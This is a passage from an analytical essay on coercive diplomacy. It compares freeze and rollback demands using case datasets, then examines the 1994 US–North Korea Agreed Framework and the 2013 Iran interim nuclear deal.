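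The other categories don't separate freeze demands from rollback demands any better. Disrupting a military adventure sounds most like a demand to stop, and it has the lowest success rate. Surrender of territory, a clear case of undoing, falls under "other major changes", which had a success rate nine percentage points higher. But one of the four successes against military adventures was American pressure on Britain over Suez in 1956, when Washington wanted both an end to the fighting and a withdrawal of troops. The categories are too mixed for the difference to show that freeze demands succeed less often.

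### Sorting 37 cases by what the coercer asked for

Jakobsen (2007), in *Coercive Diplomacy*, lists 37 attempts by Western states between 1990 and 2005 to counter military aggression, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. He treats compliance without force and compliance after limited force as two kinds of success, and counts an attempt as a failure if the coercer had to defeat the target outright. He also separates lasting successes from temporary ones, which were followed by new violations. Only five of the 37 attempts were lasting successes.

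Jakobsen states each demand, so readers can sort them into demands to stop and demands to undo, though he does not compare the two himself. In the table below, stopping means ending or freezing an activity, and undoing means withdrawing forces, restoring a government, disarming, handing people over or giving up a weapons programme. The sorting ignores other requirements, such as signing a peace plan.

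| Demand | Cases | Lasting success | Temporary success | Failure | Unclear or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop only | 14 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Undo only | 11 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Stop and undo | 11 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The case in the last row is the demand in 2002 and 2003 that Iraq declare its weapons programmes and cooperate with inspectors.

Targets complied at least temporarily with 7 of 12 demands only to stop (58 per cent) and 8 of 20 demands that included undoing something (40 per cent), excluding unclear and unfinished cases. If the type of demand made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of stopping would still occur by chance about one time in four. But lasting success was more common for demands that included undoing something (5 of 20) than for demands only to stop (none of 12). By chance alone, none of the 12 would have lasting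 success about one time in thirteen.

Even those odds overstate the evidence, because they are calculated as if the cases were independent. Three of the seven successful demands to stop were demands that Iraq stop obstructing United Nations inspectors. Thirteen of the 37 cases involved Serbia, and several of those also involved the Bosnian Serb army.

Part of the reason may be that a halt is easier to reverse. In 1998, for example, Iraq stopped obstructing inspectors and started again within months. But the coercers also applied different amounts of pressure. Three of the five lasting successes came after limited force, including 44 cruise missiles fired at Iraq in 1996 over its move into Iraqi Kurdistan. Pressure also mattered in Sechser's data, where threats accompanied by a show of force got full compliance 50 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for other threats. A fair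 test would compare demands to stop and demands to undo under similar pressure, but 37 cases are too few for that.

Haiti and Libya offer a better-controlled comparison, because the demand stayed the same while the outcome changed. Western states told Haiti's military rulers three times to step down and restore the elected president. The first two attempts relied on sanctions and failed. The third added a credible military threat, inducements and assurances, and it succeeded without a shot being fired. Libya likewise rejected terms between 1992 and 1997 that it accepted by 2003, after the coercers had added inducements and assurances. In both countries, a rollback demand failed at first but later succeeded because the coercers changed the threats, inducements or assurances that accompanied it.

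### Nuclear programmes

Jakobsen's list includes only one demand to freeze a nuclear programme, which the United States made of North Korea in 1993 and 1994. He counts it as a temporary success. From 2002 the United States demanded that North Korea end the programme, and that attempt was unfinished when he wrote. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006. This fits the idea that freezes are easier to get, but the first deal had also broken down by 2002, so the two demands did not start from the same level of trust.

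*The Right Tool for the Job*, by Petrovics, uses far more data on nuclear programmes, covering 1945 to 2012. Petrovics matches the policies that each weapons-seeking state faced in one year with changes in its nuclear facilities the next. The study counts enrichment and reprocessing facilities, weighted by scale: 1 for a laboratory, 2 for a pilot plant and 3 for a commercial plant. Any fall in the total counts as rollback and any rise as proliferation.

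This method splits freezes between two categories. When Iran suspended work in 2003, its number of operating facilities fell, so the freeze counts as a rollback. A state that agreed to build nothing new but kept its existing plants running would be recorded as "no change," the same as a state that ignored the demand. "No change" is the most common outcome, at roughly three-quarters of the years studied, and any successful freezes of this kind are mixed in with years when coercion achieved nothing.

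The results still give reason to worry that threats encourage expansion. Weapons-seeking states faced explicit military threats in 26 of the yearly observations. They expanded their facilities after six of these (23 per cent) and cut them back after two (8 per cent). Without such threats, the figures were 14 and 8 per cent. With only 26 observations, the difference in expansion could be due to chance, and in Petrovics' fuller statistical model the effect of threats is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

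Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation, especially agreements to help with civilian nuclear power, works better than coercion. In the model, such agreements multiply the odds of a rollback by about 1.8. Militarised disputes, which range from threats and shows of force to attacks, multiply them by about 2.8 but also nearly double the odds of expansion. The case for cooperation therefore rests on its lower risk of backfiring. Some of the rollbacks attributed to force may also reflect bomb damage rather than compliance. States that sign cooperation agreements may already have been more willing to cut back.

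The most successful nuclear cases in the sanctions data are South Korea and Taiwan, both of which Hufbauer and colleagues give the maximum score. In the mid-1970s both gave up plans for reprocessing plants under mild American pressure. The demands to stop came at a very early stage, when neither government had much to lose. But both were close American allies, and across all goals, sanctions succeeded 46 per cent of the time when relations had been cordial and 19 per cent when they had been antagonistic. The two cases therefore can't show whether an adversary would have stopped as readily.

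### Why comparing success rates can mislead

If coercers save rollback demands for weak targets, as Sechser's bargaining theory suggests, raw success rates will understate the freeze's advantage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weak target accepts a freeze 90 per cent of the time and a rollback 60 per cent. A tough target accepts a freeze 50 per cent of the time and a rollback 10 per cent. The freeze's success rate is then 30 percentage points higher against the weak target and 40 points higher against the tough one.

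Now suppose coercers demand a rollback from 80 of 100 weak targets and a freeze from the other 20. They demand a freeze from 90 of 100 tough targets and a rollback from the other 10. In total, freezes succeed 63 times out of 110 (57 per cent) and rollbacks 49 times out of 90 (54 per cent), so almost all of the freeze's advantage disappears from the totals.

In Sechser's data, coercers that spent more on their military than the target succeeded 36 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those that spent less. This fits his theory, but the dataset does not measure the size of demands, so it cannot show whether the stronger states failed more often because they asked for more.

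Second, the easiest targets may never enter the data. If a government quietly drops a project after a diplomatic complaint, there is no explicit military threat for Sechser to record. Downes and Glaser (2024) make a related point about nuclear-armed coercers in *Compelling with the Bomb*. When states can choose whether to enter a crisis, those that do tend to be evenly matched in capability and commitment, so the outcomes are hard to predict. This selection probably affects freezes more than rollbacks, since quietly stopping is easier than quietly dismantling something. Sechser also excludes demands to halt policies that have not yet begun, which removes some of the earliest and perhaps easiest cases.

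A coercer that has already decided on war may make a harsh demand hoping it will be refused, as Austria did with Serbia in 1914. Sechser deliberately includes such threats because the target often cannot tell at the time that they are insincere. Extreme demands are more likely to be for surrender or reversal than for a halt, so including them probably understates how often sincere rollback demands succeed.

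When a researcher judges the outcome matters most for freezes. Hufbauer and colleagues treat the North Korean dispute as two phases, a success in 1993–94 and a failure from 2002. The first phase scored 9, the lowest score that counts as a success. Jakobsen calls the same freeze a temporary success. A researcher who required permanent results would call it a failure. Researchers would learn more by recording how many years a halt lasted and how much the target would otherwise have built in that time. An eight-year freeze that collapses can benefit the coercer more than a rollback that the target reverses within two years.

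### How far the numbers go

The best-supported finding is that smaller demands succeed more often, at least when the coercer uses sanctions. A freeze is a smaller demand than a rollback of the same programme, so it should succeed more often, but a long freeze of a valuable programme may be a larger demand than a small reversal.

Jakobsen's cases suggest that coercers can get a target to stop more easily than to reverse course, but have trouble making the halt last. The evidence is thin on both points. For nuclear programmes, the datasets cannot be used to estimate how much more likely a target is to accept a freeze than a rollback, because they contain too few freeze demands and the clearest successes involved allies that had barely started their programmes.

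## What did the 1994 Agreed Framework stop, and what did it leave in place?

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on October 21, 1994. North Korea shut down the plants that produced plutonium at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, and kept them shut for eight years. But it still had the plants, about 25 kilograms of plutonium inside used reactor fuel, and whatever plutonium it had separated before inspectors arrived. After the deal collapsed at the end of 2002, North Korea probably needed no more than two years to extract several bombs' worth of plutonium from that fuel.

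### A dispute about past plutonium

In 1985 North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which barred it from making nuclear weapons, but its inspection agreement took effect only in 1992. That May it declared that it had separated plutonium from damaged fuel rods only once, in 1990, and that this had produced about 100 grams, well short of the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

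*North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) explains how the IAEA tested this claim. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a speck of plutonium shows how long ago someone purified it. Specks from the plant's equipment indicated that North Korea had purified plutonium on separate occasions in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste and the plutonium that North Korea presented should also have come from the same fuel, but their mixes of plutonium isotopes differed. The inspectors concluded that North Korea had separated more than it declared, but they could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

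American satellite photographs showed two apparent waste storage sites that North Korea had not declared and had tried to disguise. Samples from them might have settled the matter. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, its procedure for visiting undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and on March 12 it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. In June, North Korea suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

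Inspectors could also have checked the fuel in Yongbyon's one working reactor, which North Korea said was the original load from 1986. If North Korea had replaced that load in 1989, it could have extracted kilograms of plutonium from it. The inspectors wanted to sample a few hundred rods from known positions, because rods near the centre of a reactor absorb far more radiation than rods near the edge. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without letting them choose any rods, and it removed most of the fuel in under a month. It offered samples from the storage pond, but by then nobody could tell where in the reactor each rod had been.

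### From sanctions to a freeze

The United States responded by seeking UN sanctions that would tighten in stages, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. The Pentagon also planned to destroy Yongbyon with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017), Perry decided against the strike because he expected North Korea to retaliate against South Korea.

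Ashton Carter, who worked on the plan as an assistant secretary of defense, writes in Harvard Magazine's *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) that the Pentagon was confident the strike would bury the plutonium without spreading radiation. It also expected to win any war that followed, but with perhaps hundreds of thousands of casualties. South Korea's defence minister told Perry in April 1994 that another war would leave his country "totally wiped out", according to a document published by the National Security Archive (2014).

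In mid-June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung. Kim offered not to refuel the reactor or reprocess the unloaded fuel, and to let inspectors stay. On June 22 President Clinton announced a freeze during new talks and suspended the push for sanctions.

By June 1994, Washington had changed its demand. Declassified papers from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense (1994) include Perry's statement to the Senate on June 17. He said the United States had previously made talks depend on North Korea doing nothing that would prevent a full accounting of its past. North Korea had just taken such a step, but Perry said talks could resume if it verifiably froze its programme while they lasted. A memo for a White House meeting on June 30 describes the immediate objective as "locking in a freeze of the North Korean nuclear program".

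North Korea had twice refused to let inspectors investigate its past nuclear activities, at the risk of sanctions and possibly war, and then within days agreed to a halt. This fits the idea that a freeze is easier to accept. But the IAEA was insisting on a treaty right and had little to offer in return for inspections, while Kim expected the United States to provide diplomatic recognition, a promise not to attack and help with nuclear power in return for a halt.

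In *Nuclear Bargaining*, Reardon (2010) attributes the outcome to these inducements and argues that threats and sanctions made the crisis worse. The dates partly support this. On June 10 the IAEA suspended most technical aid to North Korea, which left the agency three days later. North Korea had also been discussing replacement reactors with the United States since July 1993, well before the threat of war peaked. Still, Kim made his offer while Washington was seeking sanctions and reinforcing its troops in South Korea, so the case cannot show that rewards alone would have been enough.

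### The terms

The freeze covered five facilities. Three worked: a small reactor with an electrical output of 5 megawatts, a plant that made its fuel, and the reprocessing plant. The other two were unfinished reactors of 50 and 200 megawatts. North Korea had a month to stop operating the first three and stop building the other two.

North Korea had to keep its used fuel, about 8,000 rods, in storage and was not allowed to reprocess it. The rods' magnesium-alloy casing corrodes in water, which could have given North Korea a technical reason to reprocess them, so an American team helped seal them in canisters. North Korea was to send the rods abroad at a later stage.

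In return, the United States promised to organise a consortium that would build two light-water reactors with a combined output of 2,000 megawatts by a target date of 2003. These reactors are less suited to making bomb material, and North Korea would have had to import their fuel. Until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would receive 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil in 1995 and 500,000 tons a year after that. The oil was meant to replace energy lost through the freeze, although *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Niksch, 2002) says satellite photographs reportedly showed no power lines attached to the frozen reactors. The United States also promised to give a formal assurance that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons, and both governments promised to ease trade restrictions and move toward diplomatic relations.

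| Subject | North Korea's obligation | When due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five facilities | Stop operation and construction | Within one month | Done in November 1994 |
| Used fuel | Store it, then send it abroad | Storage first, removal years later | Nearly all sealed in canisters, none sent abroad |
| Past plutonium | Answer the IAEA's questions in full | Before key parts for the new reactors arrived | Deal collapsed first |
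| Five facilities | Dismantle them | By completion of the new reactors | Deal collapsed first |

The agreement began with a freeze and postponed every rollback. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, explains that Washington made this choice because it was willing to accept uncertainty about how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but not further separation, even under inspection.

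The NPT allows reprocessing if a state declares it and admits inspectors. The freeze therefore restricted North Korea's future activity more than the treaty did, but was more lenient about its past activity. IAEA records show that in November 1994 the Security Council called the freeze a voluntary measure that went beyond North Korea's treaty obligations. North Korea remained in formal breach of its inspection agreement throughout. Critics complained that North Korea was being paid to stop doing something it should never have started.

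### What inspectors could and could not check

IAEA inspectors confirmed the shutdown between November 23 and 28, 1994, and kept a permanent presence at Yongbyon. They sealed equipment at the working plants, installed cameras, and made inspections with 20 minutes' to an hour's notice. They also took baseline photographs of the unfinished reactors and compared new ones with them a few times a year.

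GAO's *Difficulties in Accomplishing IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the IAEA was confident the five facilities had stopped. It was less sure about equipment that North Korea might have stored elsewhere. North Korea said it had made only about half of the graphite blocks needed for the 50-megawatt reactor, although Perry had expected the reactor to be finished in 1995. The inspectors could not rule out a hidden supply of blocks.

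North Korea also insisted on running the mixers in its reprocessing plant briefly each month, so that they would still work if the deal collapsed. The IAEA allowed this while its inspectors watched. Keeping the mixers working preserved North Korea's ability to break the freeze. It also protected North Korea in case the United States broke its promises, which may have been one reason North Korea accepted a freeze at all.

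Checks on North Korea's past nuclear activity went much worse. North Korea refused to allow monitoring instruments on its liquid waste tanks, which held evidence of how much plutonium it had separated. According to the United Nations (1996), North Korea wanted to link even the preservation of such evidence to progress on the deal. The IAEA warned that the chance of verifying the 1992 declaration "might be lost". The two sides held 17 rounds of technical talks, the last in November 2001, but made no progress on the key issues. The longer the checks were postponed, the harder it became to establish how much plutonium North Korea had separated.

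### How much plutonium did the freeze prevent?

Albright gives a formula for reactors of this kind. The plutonium produced in a year, in kilograms, is roughly

thermal power in megawatts × share of the year at full power × 365 × 0.0009.

The small reactor produced about 25 megawatts of heat. It would have made about 5 kilograms of plutonium a year if it ran at full power 60 per cent of the time. The larger reactor, designed to produce 50 megawatts of electricity and about 200 megawatts of heat, would have made about 40 kilograms a year.

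Albright used these rates in 1994 to project what North Korea could produce without a freeze, assuming that the 50-megawatt reactor would start in 1997 and take three years to reach full power. The table below applies the projection through the end of 2002, when the freeze ended, and counts 5 kilograms of plutonium as one bomb. It leaves out processing losses and any plutonium from before 1994 that was not in the stored fuel.

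| Scenario | Plutonium by end of 2002 | Bomb equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze, as happened | 25 kg, all still in used fuel | 5 |
| No freeze, small reactor only | 65 kg | 13 |
| No freeze, both reactors | 265 kg | 53 |

The freeze therefore prevented about 40 kilograms of new plutonium if North Korea would otherwise have run only the small reactor, and about 240 kilograms if it would also have finished the larger one on Albright's schedule. Ashton Carter's estimate that North Korea could have had enough plutonium for about 50 bombs by 2003 matches the higher figure. That estimate may be too high, since North Korea claimed to have only half the graphite it needed. If the larger reactor had started in 2000 instead of 1997, the freeze would have prevented about 120 kilograms, enough for 24 bombs. The 200-megawatt reactor could have added hundreds of kilograms, but Albright thought North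 Korea probably intended it for electricity.

Estimates of how much plutonium North Korea had separated before the freeze depend mostly on a shutdown of the small reactor for about 70 days in 1989. Albright calculated that North Korea could have removed fuel containing 7 kilograms of plutonium if it unloaded half the reactor and 14 if it unloaded all of it. NRDC's *North Korea's Nuclear Program* gives the State Department's estimate as 6 to 8 kilograms and the CIA's as 8 to 9. Niksch cites a South Korean estimate of up to 22 kilograms and a Japanese estimate of up to 24.

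In *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2006*, Albright and Brannan (2006) later treated 10 kilograms of plutonium as the maximum North Korea could have separated, and did not rule out that it had separated almost none. They calculated that the 8 to 9 kilograms estimated by the CIA would probably make only one bomb after processing losses.

On these figures, the freeze probably prevented the production of at least three times as much plutonium as North Korea had separated in the past. That supports Washington's decision to stop production first. But a country's first bomb matters more than its tenth, because one bomb may be enough to make an opponent hesitate to attack. Ashton Carter called the missing plutonium a possible "starter kit" for an arsenal, and nobody outside North Korea knew where it was.

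### Why the freeze collapsed

Under the agreement, North Korea's later obligations depended on progress with the new reactors, which fell behind schedule. The consortium broke ground in August 1997 and poured the first concrete in August 2002. By then it planned to deliver the first key nuclear parts in mid-2005, and Niksch reports that most estimates put completion well beyond 2010. Each delay gave North Korea another grievance and more time before it had to account for its past nuclear activities.

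North Korea protested long before the framework collapsed. *N. Korea Warns On Nuclear Freeze Halts DOE Cleanup at Yongbyon* (Diamond, 1998) reports that in May 1998 it complained about late reactors, late oil and continuing American sanctions, and threatened to reopen the frozen plants. According to an IAEA report, it had already halted work on the used fuel in late April, when 97 per cent of the rods were in sealed canisters. The cost of the oil rose from about $30 million in 1995 to more than $100 million, and the administration had to ask Congress for the money every year.

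North Korea also had a secret programme to enrich uranium, another way to make a bomb. Niksch dates its start to some time after 1995, reportedly with help from Pakistan. The agreement covered enrichment only indirectly, through a promise to carry out a declaration with South Korea that banned it, and provided no regular inspections for hidden plants. Inspectors at Yongbyon could therefore verify the plutonium freeze without detecting uranium enrichment elsewhere.

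In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to the programme when they confronted it. The consortium suspended oil deliveries from December. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea announced on December 12 that it was lifting the freeze because the oil had stopped. It began cutting seals and disabling cameras on December 22, ordered the inspectors out on December 27, and declared its withdrawal from the NPT effective on January 11, 2003.

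The United States had planned an air strike over the same fuel rods in 1994, but by 2002 it was poorly placed to enforce the freeze, which had no end date. It was preparing for war with Iraq, had said it did not intend to attack North Korea, and did not want to consider sanctions until it had dealt with Iraq. South Korea's president opposed sanctions altogether.

American assurances had also become less believable. In January 2002 President Bush included North Korea in an "axis of evil", and Ashton Carter thought such statements could convince its leaders that the United States would be hostile whether or not they built weapons. But Bush's statement cannot explain why North Korea started its enrichment programme, which American intelligence had been tracking since 1998.

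North Korea then reprocessed the stored fuel. Albright and Brannan estimate that it separated 20 to 28 kilograms of plutonium in 2003 and 2004, enough for four to seven bombs. The Congressional Research Service (2005) estimated that there was enough for six to eight. The small reactor also resumed producing plutonium, at 5 to 7 kilograms a year. In October 2006, North Korea tested a nuclear device.

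### Disablement in 2007 and 2008

In February 2007, North Korea agreed in talks with the United States, South Korea, China, Japan and Russia to shut down and seal Yongbyon "for the purpose of eventual abandonment". IAEA inspectors returned in July and confirmed that the five facilities had stopped. This restored the 1994 freeze, but from a much worse baseline. Albright and Brannan estimated that by mid-2006 North Korea had separated 20 to 53 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 4 to 13 weapons.

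Later that year North Korea also agreed to disable the small reactor, the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant. It had kept its reprocessing machinery in working order during the first freeze, but this time its workers removed equipment, and in June 2008 they blew up the reactor's cooling tower.

As one of the steps, workers began removing the reactor's fuel. This would delay a restart, but it also supplied used fuel that North Korea could reprocess if it repaired its reprocessing plant.

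The process broke down over promises and inspections. In August 2008 North Korea stopped work because the United States had not yet taken it off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. In September it had the IAEA remove the seals from the reprocessing plant. Washington took North Korea off the list in October and the work resumed, but the talks then failed over how to verify North Korea's account of its past production, including whether inspectors could take samples. Questions about past production had also started the 1993 crisis. After North Korea ended all cooperation, the inspectors left on April 16, 2009, and North Korea resumed reprocessing that year.

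Disablement held for less than two years, compared with eight for the original freeze. Disablement gave the other governments more warning of a restart, since repairs take time and are hard to hide at a site under observation. But it removed no plutonium, so it was worth little as a rollback unless dismantlement or removal soon followed. North Korea already had nuclear weapons when it offered further freezes from 2012 on.

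### Eight years gained, or the real issue postponed?

Supporters say the Agreed Framework kept North Korea from making plutonium for eight years, while critics say it put off the real problem, which was that North Korea kept the option to build weapons. Ashton Carter thought both sides were right, and the dates mostly support his view.

The Agreed Framework stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, and inspectors were there to confirm it from November 1994 to December 2002. After the freeze ended, North Korea took just under four years to carry out its first nuclear test. If it had begun reprocessing its spent fuel in late 1994 and progressed at the same speed, it could have tested in 1998. This is only a rough estimate, since North Korea could have continued to design weapons during the freeze, and American intelligence believed in 2001 that it had already built one or two.

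Some of the benefit also outlasted the agreement, because a long enough freeze can partly roll back an unfinished plant. In May 2006, satellite images showed no substantial construction at the 50-megawatt reactor, and Albright and Brannan thought that years of neglect and weather had set it back several more years.

The critics are right that the agreement postponed the hardest steps. It collapsed about two and a half years before the first key reactor parts were due, when North Korea did not yet have to account fully for its past nuclear activities, and dismantlement was due even later. In 1997 GAO noted that nobody was obliged to pay for dismantlement or disposal of the used fuel, which would together cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The freeze also made the problem seem less urgent. According to Ashton Carter, Washington turned to other crises after 1994 and had no wider strategy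 for North Korea when that country launched a missile over Japan in 1998.

But these dates also mean that North Korea's obligation to dismantle its plants never came due, so it never refused to meet it. We cannot tell from this case whether it would have complied if the reactors had arrived on time, although its secret enrichment work is a reason to doubt it.

The enrichment programme is weaker evidence that the United States should have insisted on a rollback at Yongbyon. Dismantling every building there in 1994 would not have stopped North Korea from enriching uranium elsewhere. Wider inspections might have stopped it, but either a freeze or a rollback would have needed them to do so.

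The used fuel is better evidence for the critics. If North Korea had sent it abroad early, it would not have had the 20 to 28 kilograms of plutonium that it separated after the deal collapsed, and the small reactor, once restarted, would have needed roughly three to six years to produce that much. North Korea would also have given up its best protection against American default before the consortium had delivered a reactor. Fischer found that the deal's American critics offered no credible alternative, and the United States may not have been able to get the fuel out through concessions it was willing to make.

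## How did the 2013 Iran interim deal combine a halt with a partial reversal?

In November 2013 Iran agreed to stop expanding its nuclear programme for six months and to dilute or convert its most highly enriched uranium. This deal paired the freeze with a small rollback from the first day, whereas the Agreed Framework had put off every rollback. Iran had ended an earlier freeze in 2005, and since 2006 had refused the UN Security Council's demand to suspend enrichment. The 2013 freeze was much less demanding because it let Iran keep enriching uranium.

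### The suspension of 2003–05

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant and a heavy-water reactor, a type well suited to making plutonium. The United States wanted the Security Council to take up the case, but Britain, France and Germany chose to negotiate. In a joint statement on October 21, 2003 (UK Parliament, *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence*), Iran said it would voluntarily suspend all enrichment and reprocessing "as defined by the IAEA". The Europeans said Iran "could expect easier access to modern technology" once it had fully resolved international concerns, but they set no date.

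The two sides soon disagreed about what Iran had suspended. Arms Control Association's *Official Proposals on the Iranian Nuclear Issue, 2003-2013* says the deal collapsed in 2004 because Iran kept working on uranium conversion, which produces the gas fed into centrifuges. The IAEA's governing board criticised Iran, and Iran resumed enrichment work. According to MEMRI, a Washington group that translates Middle Eastern media, Iran argued that it had promised only a temporary halt and that Europe had broken the deal first. In September 2004 the board gave Iran until November 25 to stop or face referral to the Security Council.

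Iran and the three European governments signed a stricter text in Paris on November 15, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication dated 26 November 2004* (2004). Iran agreed to stop making, importing, assembling, installing, testing and running centrifuges, to do no work on separating plutonium, and to halt all tests and production at its conversion plants. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Drops Key Demand, Agrees to Suspend Nuclear Enrichment* reported that Iran insisted on exempting 20 centrifuges days after the suspension took effect, but then dropped the demand.

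The Paris text specified what Iran had to stop but not for how long. It described the suspension as "a voluntary confidence building measure and not a legal obligation", to last while negotiations continued. The Europeans hoped to make it permanent, but Iran's negotiator Hossein Mousavian had already ruled that out, according to *Iran does not accept "Indefinite" enrichment suspension* (2004), a report by Iran's state news agency, IRNA.

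In March 2005 Iran offered to limit the expansion of its enrichment programme, turn all its enriched uranium into fuel rods immediately, and accept continuous inspections at key sites. Mousavian later wrote that France and Germany were ready to negotiate on this basis but that Britain vetoed it at US insistence, according to Common Dreams' *US Rejected 2005 Iranian Offer Ensuring No Nuclear Weapons* (2012). This is one participant's account, though it fits Washington's rejection of the 164-centrifuge cap Iran proposed the same year. In August the Europeans offered guaranteed reactor fuel and wider cooperation if Iran gave up enrichment and related technologies, with a review after ten years. Iran rejected the offer within days and resumed conversion.

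Harris (2020), in *Coercive Diplomacy and the Iranian Nuclear Crisis*, largely blames the rewards for the suspension not lasting. Iran expected them as soon as it complied, while the Europeans meant to deliver them later, possibly years later. The Europeans also had little to offer, because they had no economic sanctions to lift and already bought about a quarter of Iran's oil exports. Iran wanted trade, diplomatic relations and security guarantees from the United States, which stayed out of the talks. Better rewards might have prolonged the suspension, but they would not have resolved the disagreement over whether it was supposed to end.

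### The Security Council's demand

On July 31, 2006, the UN Security Council demanded in *Resolution 1696* (2006) that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, including research. The Council voted 14 to 1 and gave Iran one month to comply or face possible sanctions, according to the UN Department of Public Information's *Summary of UN Security Council 5500th Meeting* (2006). In June, the three European states, by then joined by the United States, Russia and China, had offered Iran modern reactors, fuel guarantees and a five-year fuel reserve if it suspended enrichment. Iran refused in August, citing the suspension requirement.

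The six also made suspension a condition for formal negotiations, so Iran would have had to give up its main source of bargaining power before it knew what it would get in return. The threatened punishment was light. The Council adopted four more resolutions by September 2008, but Harris describes their sanctions as largely symbolic. Russia and China were protecting their trade with Iran, so the measures mostly affected people and companies closely tied to the nuclear programme.

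Iran kept expanding its enrichment program, and by May 2008 it was running about 3,300 centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment plant, according to Crail's *Iran Presented With Revamped Incentives*. That June the six powers offered preliminary talks if Iran merely stopped expanding the program for six weeks, but Iran gave no clear answer.

Iran was more flexible about its uranium stock than about its right to enrich. In October 2009 it agreed in principle to send abroad 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, about 80 per cent of what it had, in exchange for 120 kilograms of fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor, which makes medical isotopes. Prominent Iranian politicians then attacked the plan, and Iran proposed changes that would have kept more of the uranium in the country for longer, such as exporting it in stages.

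In May 2010 Iran agreed with Brazil and Turkey to deposit the same 1,200 kilograms in Turkey. The United States, France and Russia refused. Iran had produced more low-enriched uranium, so the shipment would have removed a smaller share of its stockpile. Iran had also started enriching to 20 per cent in February. A rollback that looked valuable in October had lost much of its value by May because nothing had stopped production.

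This episode counts against the general rule that targets resist rollback more than freezes. Iran was willing, at least on paper, to export most of its uranium, but it refused to switch off its centrifuges. It could replace the uranium as long as it kept enriching, and Iranian leaders treated enrichment as a national right. The freeze demand therefore threatened something they valued more than the uranium.

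### What changed by 2013

Sanctions became much heavier. In June 2010 the Obama administration won Russian and Chinese support for a tougher resolution. Harris writes that it did so partly by arranging replacement oil for China and lifting sanctions on Russian arms exporters. American and European measures then caused most of the economic damage. In January 2012 the European Union announced an embargo on Iranian oil, and in March it cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging service used for most international bank transfers. Iran's oil sales fell from 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2012 to about 1 million in late 2013, according to the White House's *First Step Understandings Regarding the Islamic Republic of Iran's Nuclear Program*. Inflation reached 34 per cent.

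The programme had also grown. By late 2013 Iran was running about 10,200 centrifuges, three times as many as in May 2008, and had roughly 9,000 more installed but not running. It had opened a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran now had more to lose by giving up enrichment, and the six powers had more reason to accept a deal that at least stopped the growth.

American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman in July 2012. Harris, drawing on the writer Trita Parsi, reports that the Iranians would not discuss any limits until the United States recognised their right to enrich. At a second meeting in early 2013, the Americans verbally committed to accepting a small enrichment capacity, and the Iranians became willing to discuss restrictions. The other five powers did not know about the commitment.

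The six powers also reduced their public demands. In 2012 they asked Iran to stop enriching to 20 per cent, shut Fordow, and ship all its 20 per cent uranium abroad, a package known as "stop, shut and ship". By April 2013 they would let Iran keep part of the stock and suspend work at Fordow rather than shut it. Iran was offering to suspend 20 per cent enrichment and install no more centrifuges at Fordow, but wanted all sanctions lifted. Under the November deal, Iran shipped no uranium abroad and kept Fordow running, and the six powers left most sanctions in place.

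Harris concludes that Iran conceded mainly because sanctions had made further resistance too expensive, but the sequence of meetings suggests a larger role for the American concession on enrichment. In July 2012, with the oil embargo and the SWIFT ban in force, the Iranians still refused to discuss limits. They changed their position only after the offer on enrichment. But the sanctions were also doing more harm each month. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised economic recovery, and his negotiators held out for immediate relief.

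Heavier sanctions made refusing more harmful to Iran, and a smaller demand meant it had to give up less to comply, so either change would have lowered its compliance threshold. The two changes came so close together that we cannot tell from this case whether either would have been enough alone.

### The terms, sorted

Iran and the six powers agreed to the *Joint Plan of Action* in Geneva on November 24, 2013. It took effect on January 20, 2014, for six months, and the parties could renew it by mutual consent.

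| Subject | What Iran agreed to do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment above 5 per cent | Stop, and disconnect the linked cascades that made it possible | Freeze, with some disablement |
| Stock of nearly 20 per cent uranium | Dilute half to 5 per cent or less, and turn half into oxide for reactor fuel | Rollback |
| Natanz | Install no more centrifuges and leave idle ones idle | Freeze |
| Fordow | Run only the 4 cascades, out of 16, that were already enriching | Freeze |
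| Centrifuge manufacture | Make only replacements for damaged machines | Freeze |
| Stock of uranium up to 5 per cent | Keep producing, but convert the new output to oxide | Cap |
| Arak heavy-water reactor | Do not start it, make or test fuel for it, or install remaining parts | Freeze |
| Reprocessing and new enrichment sites | None | Freeze |
| Centrifuge research | Continue existing work without accumulating enriched uranium | Freeze at the current level |

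Most of the terms were freezes, but they froze equipment more than activity. Iran still ran about 9,200 of its 15,420 first-generation centrifuges at Natanz and 696 at Fordow. It could not feed uranium into the rest, or into 1,008 machines of a more advanced design at Natanz. Otherwise, Iran could have nearly doubled the number in operation without building any more.

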